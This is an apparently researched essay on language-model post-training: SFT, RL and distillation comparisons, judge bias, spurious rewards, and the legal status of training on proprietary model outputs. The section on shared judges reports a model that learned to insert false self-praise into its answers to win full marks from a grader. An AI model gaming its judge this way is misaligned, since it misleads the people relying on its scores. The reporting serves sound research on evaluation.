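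The study explains the strength of imitation with a simplified bandit problem, in which a model picks one of 100 actions instead of writing text. The teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile of reward, and the student picks actions around the 40th. For SFT, the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices, which brings it to about the teacher's level. For feedback, a judge with perfect knowledge of the rewards compares 500,000 pairs of the student's own choices. The researchers then fit a reward model r to these comparisons and calculate the best policy under the usual RL objective, with β = 0.1.

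This policy was better than the original student but still well below the teacher. A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the student's choices form a bell curve around rank 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and the reward rises by 0.01 per rank. The best policy multiplies each action's probability by exp(r / β) and rescales the results, which shifts the centre of the curve by

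variance × slope / β = 100 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 10 ranks

That takes the student to rank 50, 30 ranks short of the teacher. In theory, a β of 0.025 would take it to rank 80. But the student rarely picked actions ranked that high, so the reward model was trained on few of them and its scores for them are unreliable.

On-policy RL, in which the model keeps generating new responses during training, can partly avoid this problem. Once the student reaches rank 50, the judge compares its new responses, and the next round starts from there. If the spread stays the same, four rounds that each gain 10 ranks bring the student to the teacher's level, and a fifth takes it past that level. Imitation alone would normally stop near the teacher's level.

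Sharma and colleagues also warn against concluding that human feedback is unnecessary. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, and paid writers may have little incentive to do their best. Human preferences can therefore contain information that human-written examples lack. GPT-4, by contrast, can easily write a good answer, and having it compare two may cost more because it must process both.

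### Does the result hold for newer models?

The closest retest, *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), used on-policy RL instead of DPO. The students were small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 chat models, and the teachers were larger models from the same families. The teacher received a rubric with each question and wrote answers to satisfy it. The student then learned to imitate those answers through SFT. In the RL stage, Qwen3-32B scored the student's own answers against the rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded the final models on a scale where 1 means an answer meets every criterion.

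| Student and benchmark | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, health questions | 0.513 | 0.583 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, research questions | 0.598 | 0.672 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, health questions | 0.471 | 0.602 | 0.526 |

Across the tests, including three similar ones with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, RL after SFT raised scores by between 0.055 and 0.203. Feedback therefore still helped after the student had imitated a larger model. For Llama, RL alone scored higher than SFT followed by RL, so the SFT stage did harm.

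These results don't contradict the 2024 finding, because the judge was again probably stronger than the teacher, at least for the Qwen students. The judge, Qwen3-32B, is newer than the Qwen2.5-32B teacher and about the same size. A direct test would use the same model as teacher and judge, as Sharma and colleagues did.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. With RL afterwards, this beat SFT with RL in all seven tests. Both methods used the same teacher, so a stronger teacher can't explain the difference, but a poorly tuned SFT baseline might.

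In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) found this problem in four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten SFT. When they tuned each method's learning rate separately and used only the teacher's successful responses for SFT, the advantage shrank in all four. Filtering also gives SFT new information about which responses were correct, so better tuning doesn't explain the whole change.

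In the paper's own experiments, the teachers were trained from the same starting model as the student, so no stronger outside model was involved. SFT and on-policy distillation did about equally well on the teachers' tasks, although on-policy distillation took 14.8 times as many GPU-hours in one setting and 23.1 times as many in the other. The methods differed more on other tasks, where SFT with Qwen3-8B lost 3.0 points in the first setting and 2.0 in the second, while on-policy distillation lost 0.8 in the first and gained 0.6 in the second.

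*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (November 2026) describes models trained to reconstruct another model's reasoning from its final answer. The SFT version learned from the same genuine reasoning that DPO used as its preferred examples, but the DPO version was also trained on rejected examples. DPO's reconstructions matched the intended source more often, by 2.7 to 6.9 percentage points for four model families. This difference is a fair estimate of what adding the rejected examples contributes, though only for this narrow task.

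A good SFT result doesn't show that preference training is unnecessary, because the teacher may already have had it. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on its small models, compares two versions of a larger Mistral model as SFT teachers. The version with preference training was always a substantially better teacher, and its students kept their advantage after their own preference training. Developers who imitate GPT-4 may likewise be able to skip preference training only because OpenAI had already applied it to GPT-4.

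### Separating the data from the algorithm

New algorithms often arrive with new preference data, which, like a new teacher model, makes it hard to tell how much of a gain came from the algorithm. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Ai2's Tulu 2 13B with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Depending on the dataset, the average score over 11 benchmarks ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to the same size.

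| Preference data | Source of the labels | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | people | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Stack Exchange | user votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | people | 54.7 | 55.9 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. But a team that compared DPO on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4's labels, with PPO on HH-RLHF, which has human labels, would find DPO ahead by 3.1 points. The team might credit the algorithm, when DPO would be ahead because of the change in labels.

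UltraFeedback's high score may not come from GPT-4's labels, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. Two datasets from the AlpacaFarm project are more closely matched. The one with GPT-4's preferences scored 56.9 and the one with human preferences scored 56.2, though the first had twice as many pairs. Ivison and colleagues attribute much of UltraFeedback's strength to its separate ratings for each aspect of a response. HelpSteer, which has human ratings of this kind, reached 58.0 with only 9,270 examples.

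Large differences between algorithms can also disappear in a different setting. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implemented 51 algorithms in one codebase and trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. None of the 19 alternatives to ordinary DPO was significantly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, was the worst of five main methods at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7%) and the best at 7 billion (85.8%). At the smaller size, the best and worst of the five were 19.3 points apart on the school problems but 0.54 points apart on a harder mathematics test.

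The finding that no variant beats DPO is weaker than it sounds. One variant scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but with only five runs of each, the difference missed the strict significance threshold. The variants also shared the same learning rate and β, which can put a method at a disadvantage. SimPO, for example, averages over a response's length, so the same β has a much weaker effect than in DPO.

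Li's comparison of SFT with DPO also changes both the data and the algorithm. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO used preference pairs drawn from the model's own answers. No proprietary model served as teacher or judge, but the comparison still can't show how SFT and DPO would differ with equivalent data.

### Improvement from random rewards

Sometimes a gain comes from neither the teacher nor the judge. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL on mathematics problems, varying only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

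| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a standard measure of how much signal a noisy reward carries:

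J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

A perfect checker has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The theory predicts that a model trained with J = 0 will drift without learning anything in particular. The 21.4 points must therefore have come from the model and the training algorithm.

Shao, Li and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before RL, the model wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run it. It got 61% of those solutions right, compared with about a third of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to above 90%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points.

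Random rewards could strengthen this habit because of how the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), limits updates. GRPO compares the rewards for several responses to the same question, so without the limit, random rewards should cancel out on average. Once a token's probability has moved too far, for example outside 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value, GRPO discards updates that would move it further.

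With those limits, a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Every upward push therefore counts, while downward pushes stop counting below 0.72. A token that starts at 0.1 can reach both its limits, 0.08 and 0.12. Over many random rewards, likely tokens tend to become even more likely. When the researchers switched off this clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

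The effect depended strongly on the base model. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the model's training data was collected. The other rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Memorisation of older test questions could also explain this pattern. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that it does, and reports that only correct rewards produced stable gains on a newly made dataset. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model for a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. But it treats any question the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards as leaked, which partly assumes the conclusion.

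*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises how clipping makes a model's choices less varied. Its researchers believe their training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, but the model could still have memorised test questions. Memorisation and clipping could both contribute, since clipping would strengthen a memorised answer just as it strengthens a habit.

The starting score can be misleading too, because a method can raise it just by making up for a poor prompt, without teaching the model much. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as RL with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat few-shot prompting, which adds a few solved examples to the prompt and requires no training.

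A student model can also improve during distillation without needing the teacher's knowledge. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a fixed penalty on the student's least likely tokens worked about as well as the teacher's signal. The student in that experiment gained from avoiding its own unlikely choices.

Judges still matter, but a large gain is poor evidence that a judge was accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Shen and colleagues found that reward models also tolerate noisy labels, keeping between 79% and 95% of their accuracy when 30% of the training labels were reversed. If an open-weight judge does as well as GPT-4 in one pipeline,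 the two may still differ considerably in accuracy.

### What a sound comparison holds fixed

To credit a gain to an algorithm, researchers have to hold constant everything else that could cause it. They then need to vary some of those things to see how far the result extends.

| Component | Keep the same for every method | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Questions, filtering and number of examples | Questions from a different source |
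| Teacher | Model, version and instructions | SFT on the judge's own answers |
| Training judge | Model, version and rubric | Random or shuffled scores |
| Base model | Exact starting weights | A base model from another family |
| Evaluator | Judge, grading instructions and prompt format | A second judge, or people |

Testing SFT on the judge's own answers changed how researchers interpreted AI feedback in 2024. A team can also easily test how much the judge contributes by shuffling its scores. If GPT-4 scores eight responses to a prompt, the team can assign the same eight scores to those responses in random order and train again. The algorithm and the spread of scores stay the same, but the scores no longer reflect GPT-4's judgement, so any improvement that remains can't be due to that judgement.

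A fair comparison keeps most conditions the same across methods, but lets each method use its own best hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, found with the same tuning budget. Xie and colleagues found that the learning rate alone could change SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points, and that the best rates for SFT were about five times those for on-policy distillation. A shared rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

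A hidden dependency affects the comparison only if it differs between methods or changes how well one of them works. If the base model learned from GPT-4's text, both methods start with that advantage. But if GPT-5 filtered the new method's prompts and the baseline used unfiltered ones, the filter may account for the gain. An audit of a claim about methods should therefore trace both pipelines and look for differences.

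### When every method shares one judge

Suppose all the methods use the same training judge, and that judge also grades the results. A model's score is then its true quality q plus the judge's bias towards it, b. The difference between methods A and B is

score(A) − score(B) = (q(A) − q(B)) + (b(A) − b(B))

If the judge overrates an RL model and an SFT model by 5 points each, the bias cancels out when their scores are compared. If it overrates the RL model by 8 points and the SFT model by 3, the bias shifts the comparison 5 points in the RL model's favor.

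| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| A gets higher scores from this judge than B | Yes |
| A does better on tasks with checkable answers | Yes, for models trained with this judge |
| A gives better answers by human standards | Only if the judge's bias is similar for both |
| A would also win with another judge | Not without testing |
| A works without a stronger model | No |

PPO's advantage over DPO is an example of the second claim. The advantage averaged 2.9 points on coding benchmarks, where programs check the answers and no judge's bias can affect the scores. PPO's 3.4-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 is less certain, because a GPT-4 model judges that benchmark and GPT-4 also labelled two of the five training datasets.

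RL is especially likely to break the condition in the third claim, because it rewards whatever the judge mistakenly accepts. In the science task, Wang, Shi and colleagues found that the model trained with SFT and then RL had learned to praise its own answers. One response included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. After 600 steps of RL, 75.2% of responses contained such self-praise, compared with 1.7% for the model that had started with on-policy distillation.

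The researchers then had the same judge regrade those responses, with instructions not to reward such claims. The SFT model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap grew from 0.064 to 0.485, so sharing a judge had hidden most of the difference between the methods.

The fourth claim is uncertain partly because some judges are easier for a model to exploit than others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3-70B accepted responses containing only a single symbol or a phrase such as "Thought Process:" 80.6% of the time on average, while GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. An algorithm that optimizes reward aggressively might therefore do well with GPT-4o as the judge and fail with Llama. To rule this out, a team has to train each method with at least two judges and check whether the ranking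 changes. Regrading finished responses with a second judge takes much less compute, but it can't show what each method would have learned from that judge.

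## Do licences and terms of use permit this training, and do they bind anyone?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. The bans probably cover ratings from a judge model as well as text from a teacher model. But they are contract terms, so they bind only people who agreed to them. Someone who downloads a dataset that another team made with GPT-4 usually hasn't agreed to them.

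It is also doubtful that a US court would enforce the bans against the customers themselves. Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain why in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. When they wrote, they knew of no AI company that had sought damages or an injunction over its terms, although some had suspended accounts.

### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's ban has hardly changed since March 2023. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, forbid users from using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" and from extracting output automatically.

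Developers who call GPT models from their own software come under a separate business agreement. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI bans the same thing but makes two exceptions. Customers may use output to fine-tune models through OpenAI's service. They may also use it to train models whose main purpose is to classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute those models or sell access to them. Both exceptions were already in OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023).

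Anthropic restricts the use of its service rather than the use of outputs. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not access Claude to build a competing product, which includes training competing models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. They also may not support anyone else's attempt to do so. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* states the rule more broadly, as a ban on training or developing AI models without the company's written permission. The narrower contract presumably governs in a dispute.

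Google's terms for its Gemini API in May 2024, which Henderson and Lemley quote, resemble Anthropic's. Customers could not use the service "to develop models that compete with the Services".

Meta's rules work differently because users download the weights and run Llama themselves. The Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model, or "any output or results" from it, to improve any other large language model. It exempted models derived from Llama 2, but not models that did not compete with Meta. Llama 3 kept this ban in April 2024. Three months later, Llama 3.1 replaced it with a rule that lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

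Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines "compete". A free research model with 8 billion parameters is unlikely to take many customers from OpenAI, but it may do the same kind of work as something OpenAI sells. Much of the argument over an open pipeline such as DR Tulu, whose developers used GPT-5 as a teacher, would be about what "compete" means.

### Does a rating count as output?

OpenAI defines output in its business agreement as what its services produce from the customer's input. If a developer sends GPT-4 four responses and gets back a rating and a reason for each, both the ratings and the reasons are output. The scores that GPT-4.1-mini gave DR Tulu during RL are also output, as are the ratings GPT-5 gave the questions that DR Tulu's developers were choosing among.

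It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that depends on ratings only through another model. Suppose a team has GPT-4.1 grade 100,000 web pages, trains a small classifier on the grades, uses the classifier to select ten million pages, and trains a chat model on those. The classifier falls under OpenAI's exception as long as the team keeps it private. The chat model does not, but the team could argue that it used the classifier's choices, not GPT-4.1's output, to develop the chat model. Microsoft's terms for Copilot, its AI assistant, leave less room for this argument because they forbid using data from the service to improve another AI service "directly or indirectly". OpenAI's ban does not include that phrase.

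Open pipelines have a particular problem with the classifier exception, because publishing a classifier counts as distributing it, and the team would then have to show that it doesn't compete with OpenAI. That is easy for a small filter that grades web pages but harder for Prometheus, which its developers presented as an alternative to GPT-4 for grading.

Under Anthropic's and Google's terms, it largely doesn't matter what counts as output. A team that uses Claude to score responses while training a competing model is accessing Claude to build that model, whether or not the scores are output. The wording may even cover using Claude as an evaluation judge, for example if a team has it compare twenty saved versions of its model and releases the winner.

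Meta's old ban included the words "or results", which suggests that it covered the Llama 3 ratings behind SmolLM3's mathematics data. Adhikesaven and colleagues left that question open. It is much more doubtful that the selections made by the classifier trained on those ratings are also "results" of Llama.

| Terms | What they restrict | Training judge's scores | Evaluation judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
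| OpenAI | Using output to develop competing models | Probably covered | Covered if choosing a version counts as developing |
| Anthropic | Using Claude to build a competing product | Covered | Probably covered |
| Google (2024) | Using Gemini to develop competing models | Covered | Probably covered |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Using output or results to improve other language models | Probably covered | Unclear |
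| Llama 3.1 | The new model's name | Naming rule probably applies | Unclear |

### People who only download the data

A copyright holder can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, but a company with only a contract can normally sue only the other party to it. Henderson and Lemley point out that OpenAI provides text without attaching terms that stay with it when it is passed on. If a customer posts that text online and a stranger trains a model on it, the stranger has not agreed to anything with OpenAI.

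Vicuna's developers were in roughly this position when they collected ChatGPT conversations that other people had posted. So were Zephyr's developers when they trained on UltraFeedback, because a different team had collected the ratings from GPT-4.

Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that OpenAI's restrictions don't follow the data, because OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the user, who can then publish it under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. He seems right about people who get the data from that user. But owning the output doesn't release the original user from a promise not to build a competitor with it.

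Many people who download such datasets also have OpenAI accounts and so have agreed to OpenAI's terms, but the May 2025 business agreement probably doesn't cover other people's data. It defines input as what the customer and the customer's own users submit, and output as what comes back, excluding responses generated for other users. On a literal reading, a customer could train on someone else's GPT-4 ratings without using "Output". Meta's old ban had no such limit, so anyone who accepted the Llama 3 licence promised not to use any Llama 3 output to improve another model, whoever had generated it.

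The person who first publishes the data is more exposed. Henderson and Lemley think a company might have a claim against a customer who worked with a third party to get around the terms. They also note that AI companies generally allow customers to share outputs, which weakens the claim. Anthropic's ban on supporting a third party's attempt at restricted conduct seems to address this gap. Generating a dataset to a competitor's order is much more clearly "support" than posting a general-purpose dataset for anyone to use.

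### Why copyright gives the companies little help

The companies have to rely on contracts because they probably own no copyright in what their models write. US copyright law requires a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The Office won't register the poem because the machine determines its rhymes, words and structure.

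People can own what they add themselves, for instance by rewriting the text heavily or writing a sufficiently creative prompt. Henderson and Lemley observe that this would give rights to the user and none to OpenAI. A bare rating, such as "4", is even less likely to qualify for copyright than a poem, because it contains almost nothing that anyone could have authored.

Henderson and Lemley think model weights are probably not copyrightable either. An automatic process sets the billions of weights, and people control only the data and the training method. The weights also work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't protect procedures. Henderson and Lemley expect that only a test case will settle the question.

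If they are right, licences like Llama's lose most of their legal force. An ordinary open-source licence works because the owner can withdraw permission to copy and then sue for infringement. Without copyright, the Llama licence is at most a contract with those who clicked "agree" on an official download page, and people often re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. In 2023 Meta sent takedown requests over unofficial copies of the first LLaMA model, but it gave up after the copies had spread and some recipients had begun to object.

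### Would a court enforce the contract?

Online contracts are easy to form in the United States. Most courts accept posted terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them, and companies such as Anthropic go further and require users to agree before opening an account. But courts can override a valid contract, and Henderson and Lemley argue that bans on building competing models are especially vulnerable.

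Their main reason is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, including contract law. If Congress has left material free for anyone to copy, a state-law claim that stops people from copying it may be invalid. US appeals courts disagree about when this rule applies to contracts.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a contract that prohibited commercial use of a database. It reasoned that contract rights aren't equivalent to copyright because a contract affects only its parties, whereas copyright affects everyone. Several other appeals courts have followed it.

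The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribed song lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement. The court rejected the contract claim because Genius was using it to control copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley see distillation as almost the same situation, with an AI company in Genius's place.

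A Californian case, *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), took a broader approach. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them, which X's terms prohibited. Judge William Alsup found that X's claims conflicted with copyright law in three ways:

- X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, so it had no right to keep others from copying them.
- A blanket ban would cancel fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.
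- The claims would give X control over material that Congress meant to leave free, such as user names and counts of likes.

Henderson and Lemley think a ban on training competitors would fail for the same reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law for customers outside Europe, so the case could easily come up in a dispute over their terms. But a trial court decided it, so other judges don't have to follow it.

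The companies have reasonable replies. Their business customers pay, and even courts that apply preemption strictly have often enforced promises to pay for material, although Judge Alsup counted X's wish to be paid against it. He was also ruling on standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, and he expressly set aside contracts negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A large AI company that negotiates its own agreement with OpenAI would have trouble presenting itself as an ordinary web user. OpenAI could also argue that its ban restricts only how customers use the text, since they are free to copy and publish it. Henderson and Lemley accept a similar argument for bans on harmful uses such as disinformation, but they doubt it would work for a ban on competition.

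Competition law is a separate obstacle. A company may usually choose its customers, but courts are more suspicious when it requires them not to compete with it. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred the customer from developing competing software for 99 years.

Even a successful claim might not be worth much. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, neither side can recover lost profits, and damages can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits don't cover indemnities, but they apparently do cover breaches of the competition rule. OpenAI's terms allow claims for lost profits when a customer breaks its restrictions, but they set a similar 12-month limit on total damages, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. For a project like Alpaca, the limit would be the cost of the data, under $500,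 unless a tribunal found the breach wilful.

An injunction would be more useful to the companies, and both contracts let them seek one. Most other disputes go to private arbitration, so there may be few public rulings even if they start enforcing their terms. The companies can also suspend an account without going to a court or arbitrator.

Henderson and Lemley also doubt that the companies want a test case. The companies trained their models on other people's websites, sometimes apparently against those sites' terms. A ruling that such terms are enforceable could help the websites sue them, while a ruling against enforcement would leave the companies unable to enforce their own terms.

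### How licence labels get lost

Most developers who find a dataset on Hugging Face will check only its licence label, such as "MIT". Two audits from 2026 indicate that these labels are a poor guide to what the original owners allowed. Neither audit covers terms of use like OpenAI's, so they aren't direct evidence about GPT-4's ratings. But they show that restrictions are easily lost even when the owners tried to attach them to the data.

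The first audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026), looked at 28,724 chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub, all labelled with permissive licences. These licences allow almost any use, but people who redistribute the material must include the licence text and copyright notice.

| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
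|---|---|---|---|
| Have both licence text and copyright notice | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Most of the failures were missing licence texts; 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models didn't include the full licence. Only 27.59% of the models trained on a properly documented dataset kept its notice, and only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a properly documented model.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that a licence label without the licence text may not give anyone permission to use the work. That is possible in principle, but the practical risk seems low when the owner chose the label, because few people who mark their own work "MIT" are likely to sue someone for relying on that label.

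The risk is greater when somebody else chose the label. Later in 2026, several of the same researchers studied 232,270 chains containing 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Trust the Label*). They found that 62.3% of the chains included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence, which means that by default its owner keeps all rights. Yet when the dataset had no licence, the model trained on it had one in 88.8% of chains.

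For example, 1,656 of the applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model labelled Apache 2.0, which is a permissive licence. The label doesn't show that nine of the model's 21 declared training datasets have no declared licence, or that three have share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to pass it on under the same terms.

In the remaining chains, every link had a licence, and the researchers checked how often each type of licence carried over from dataset to application. Permissive licences did so in 95.1% of cases, but each type with substantial restrictions did so in under 7%. Share-alike licences, for instance, were on the dataset in 15,678 chains and still on the application in 739, or 4.7%.

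Licences written specifically for AI models, such as Llama's, were on both the dataset and the model in 55.8% of cases but carried over from model to application in only 4.2%. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, which prohibits certain harmful uses. Of the 321 applications that use StarCoder and declare a licence, 314 don't keep that type of licence.

These figures describe labels, and changing a label doesn't always break an obligation. For example, if an application loads StarCoder by name from Hugging Face and puts an MIT label on its own code, that label covers only the code, and StarCoder's licence still applies to StarCoder. It is also unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, which it would have to for a share-alike licence to carry over. The 62.3% may also be too high, because Jewitt and colleagues treat the label "other" as no licence,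 although some owners use it for terms they wrote themselves.

Only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data in the standard field. For the rest, a user has no starting point for checking the upstream licences.

Part of the problem would be fairly easy to fix, because the top 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model was trained on unlicensed data. If the owners of a few dozen widely used datasets stated their terms, many chains would become much clearer.

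### The accusations against Chinese developers

The best-known disputes over distillation have been public accusations against Chinese companies. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in early 2025, shortly after the release of R1. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude through fraudulent accounts.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, its case is stronger than the typical one in two ways. The accused companies used Claude directly, so they couldn't say they had merely downloaded someone else's data, and the complaint about false accounts doesn't depend on who owns the outputs. Anthropic's terms would cover the grading tasks it attributes to DeepSeek as well as any text the companies imitated. But Anthropic would still have to prove who was behind the accounts and then enforce a judgment in China.

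The Next Web (September 2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reported that an advisory from three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. An advisory can support new restrictions or warn customers, but it isn't a legal ruling, and distillation is not in itself illegal.

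Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The technique is common, and American researchers use it too, but that doesn't answer the complaint about breaking a provider's terms. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

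The other common objection is that American companies did much the same to authors and websites. Henderson and Lemley make this objection in legal terms, arguing that AI companies claim fair use when they train on other people's text, then use contracts to deny competitors the same argument. Fair use is a defence against copyright claims, so a distiller doesn't need it if a model's outputs have no copyright. Fair use matters here mainly because it was one of Judge Alsup's reasons for overriding X's contract.

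Later court decisions don't settle whether the comparison holds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held in 2025 that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Jewitt and colleagues recount that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and that a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. By analogy, how a company got access to Claude may matter more than the training itself.

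In another 2025 case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court rejected a fair use defence from a company that had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues note that courts and the Copyright Office both consider whether the new work competes with the original. A distilled model would often compete with the model whose outputs it was trained on. But Thomson Reuters held copyright in its summaries, which OpenAI and Anthropic probably don't have in their models' outputs.

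The accusation against Alibaba matters most for open pipelines elsewhere, because many of them, including DR Tulu and Olmo 3, have used its Qwen models. If Alibaba did train Qwen on outputs from American models, these projects depend on those models indirectly, through Qwen. Their developers would not have broken any promise to OpenAI or Anthropic by using Qwen, but they couldn't truthfully describe their models as free of proprietary influence.

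### What this means for academic and non-profit projects

Universities get no general exemption. OpenAI's *Education terms* contain the same ban on competing models as its consumer terms, and Anthropic requires approval. Limiting a model to academic use, as Taori and colleagues did with Alpaca, doesn't lift the ban, although it may help show that the model doesn't compete. Otherwise, these projects depend largely on the companies' considerable tolerance. Many teams have openly published datasets of GPT-4 outputs, and Henderson and Lemley knew of no lawsuit over them.

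A team that breaks OpenAI's or Anthropic's restrictions is more likely to lose access than to be sued. Both companies can suspend customers for violations. A team that has already stored its teacher's responses could continue without the account, but one whose judge scores new responses throughout RL would have to stop, or finish with a different judge and explain why its results are not comparable.

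The terms also discourage the documentation that makes hidden dependence traceable. A team that names the model behind every example publishes evidence that could be used against it, and it would be harder to accuse if it wrote only "synthetic data". Uncertain terms can have this effect even if no court would enforce them. One reason Henderson and Lemley give for not enforcing such terms is that they chill good-faith research.

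A legally cautious company that builds products on open models may reject a model with GPT-4 ratings in its training history, even if OpenAI would probably lose in court, because the company doesn't want to be the test case. It may then choose a model with a poorly documented history, which could contain just as much GPT-4 supervision.

Naming the upstream model helps but does not settle the legal position. For the 1,000 DR Tulu examples from Scholar QA, a lawyer would need to know which organisation's account called Claude, which terms applied at the time, whether Anthropic had given permission, and whether the people who trained DR Tulu had themselves agreed to those terms.

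## Can alignment be done openly without frontier supervision?

A team could avoid the legal doubts and the hidden dependence by leaving proprietary models out of post-training. Developers have tried human labels, open-weight teachers, pairs of small models, and rewards for answers that a program can check. Some of these substitutes do about as well as a proprietary model at one stage of training. But none of the pipelines described here is known to be free of proprietary models at every stage, because the prompts, the starting model or the substitute's own training data often depend on them.

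### Human labels

In April 2023, the volunteer project OpenAssistant released one of the first general-purpose sets of human preference data. It was multilingual and free for commercial use, but the prompts were simple and there was little quality control. Nvidia's researchers ran into its limitations when they trained on it, so they built their own dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023). About 200 American contractors rated its 37,120 samples. The data-labelling company Scale AI wrote about half of the prompts, and the rest came from templates.

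*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort, with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3 and gave a short reason. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. The responses came from 17 models whose terms allowed commercial use, none of them GPT or Claude models. In conversations with several turns, the researchers also replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with new ones.

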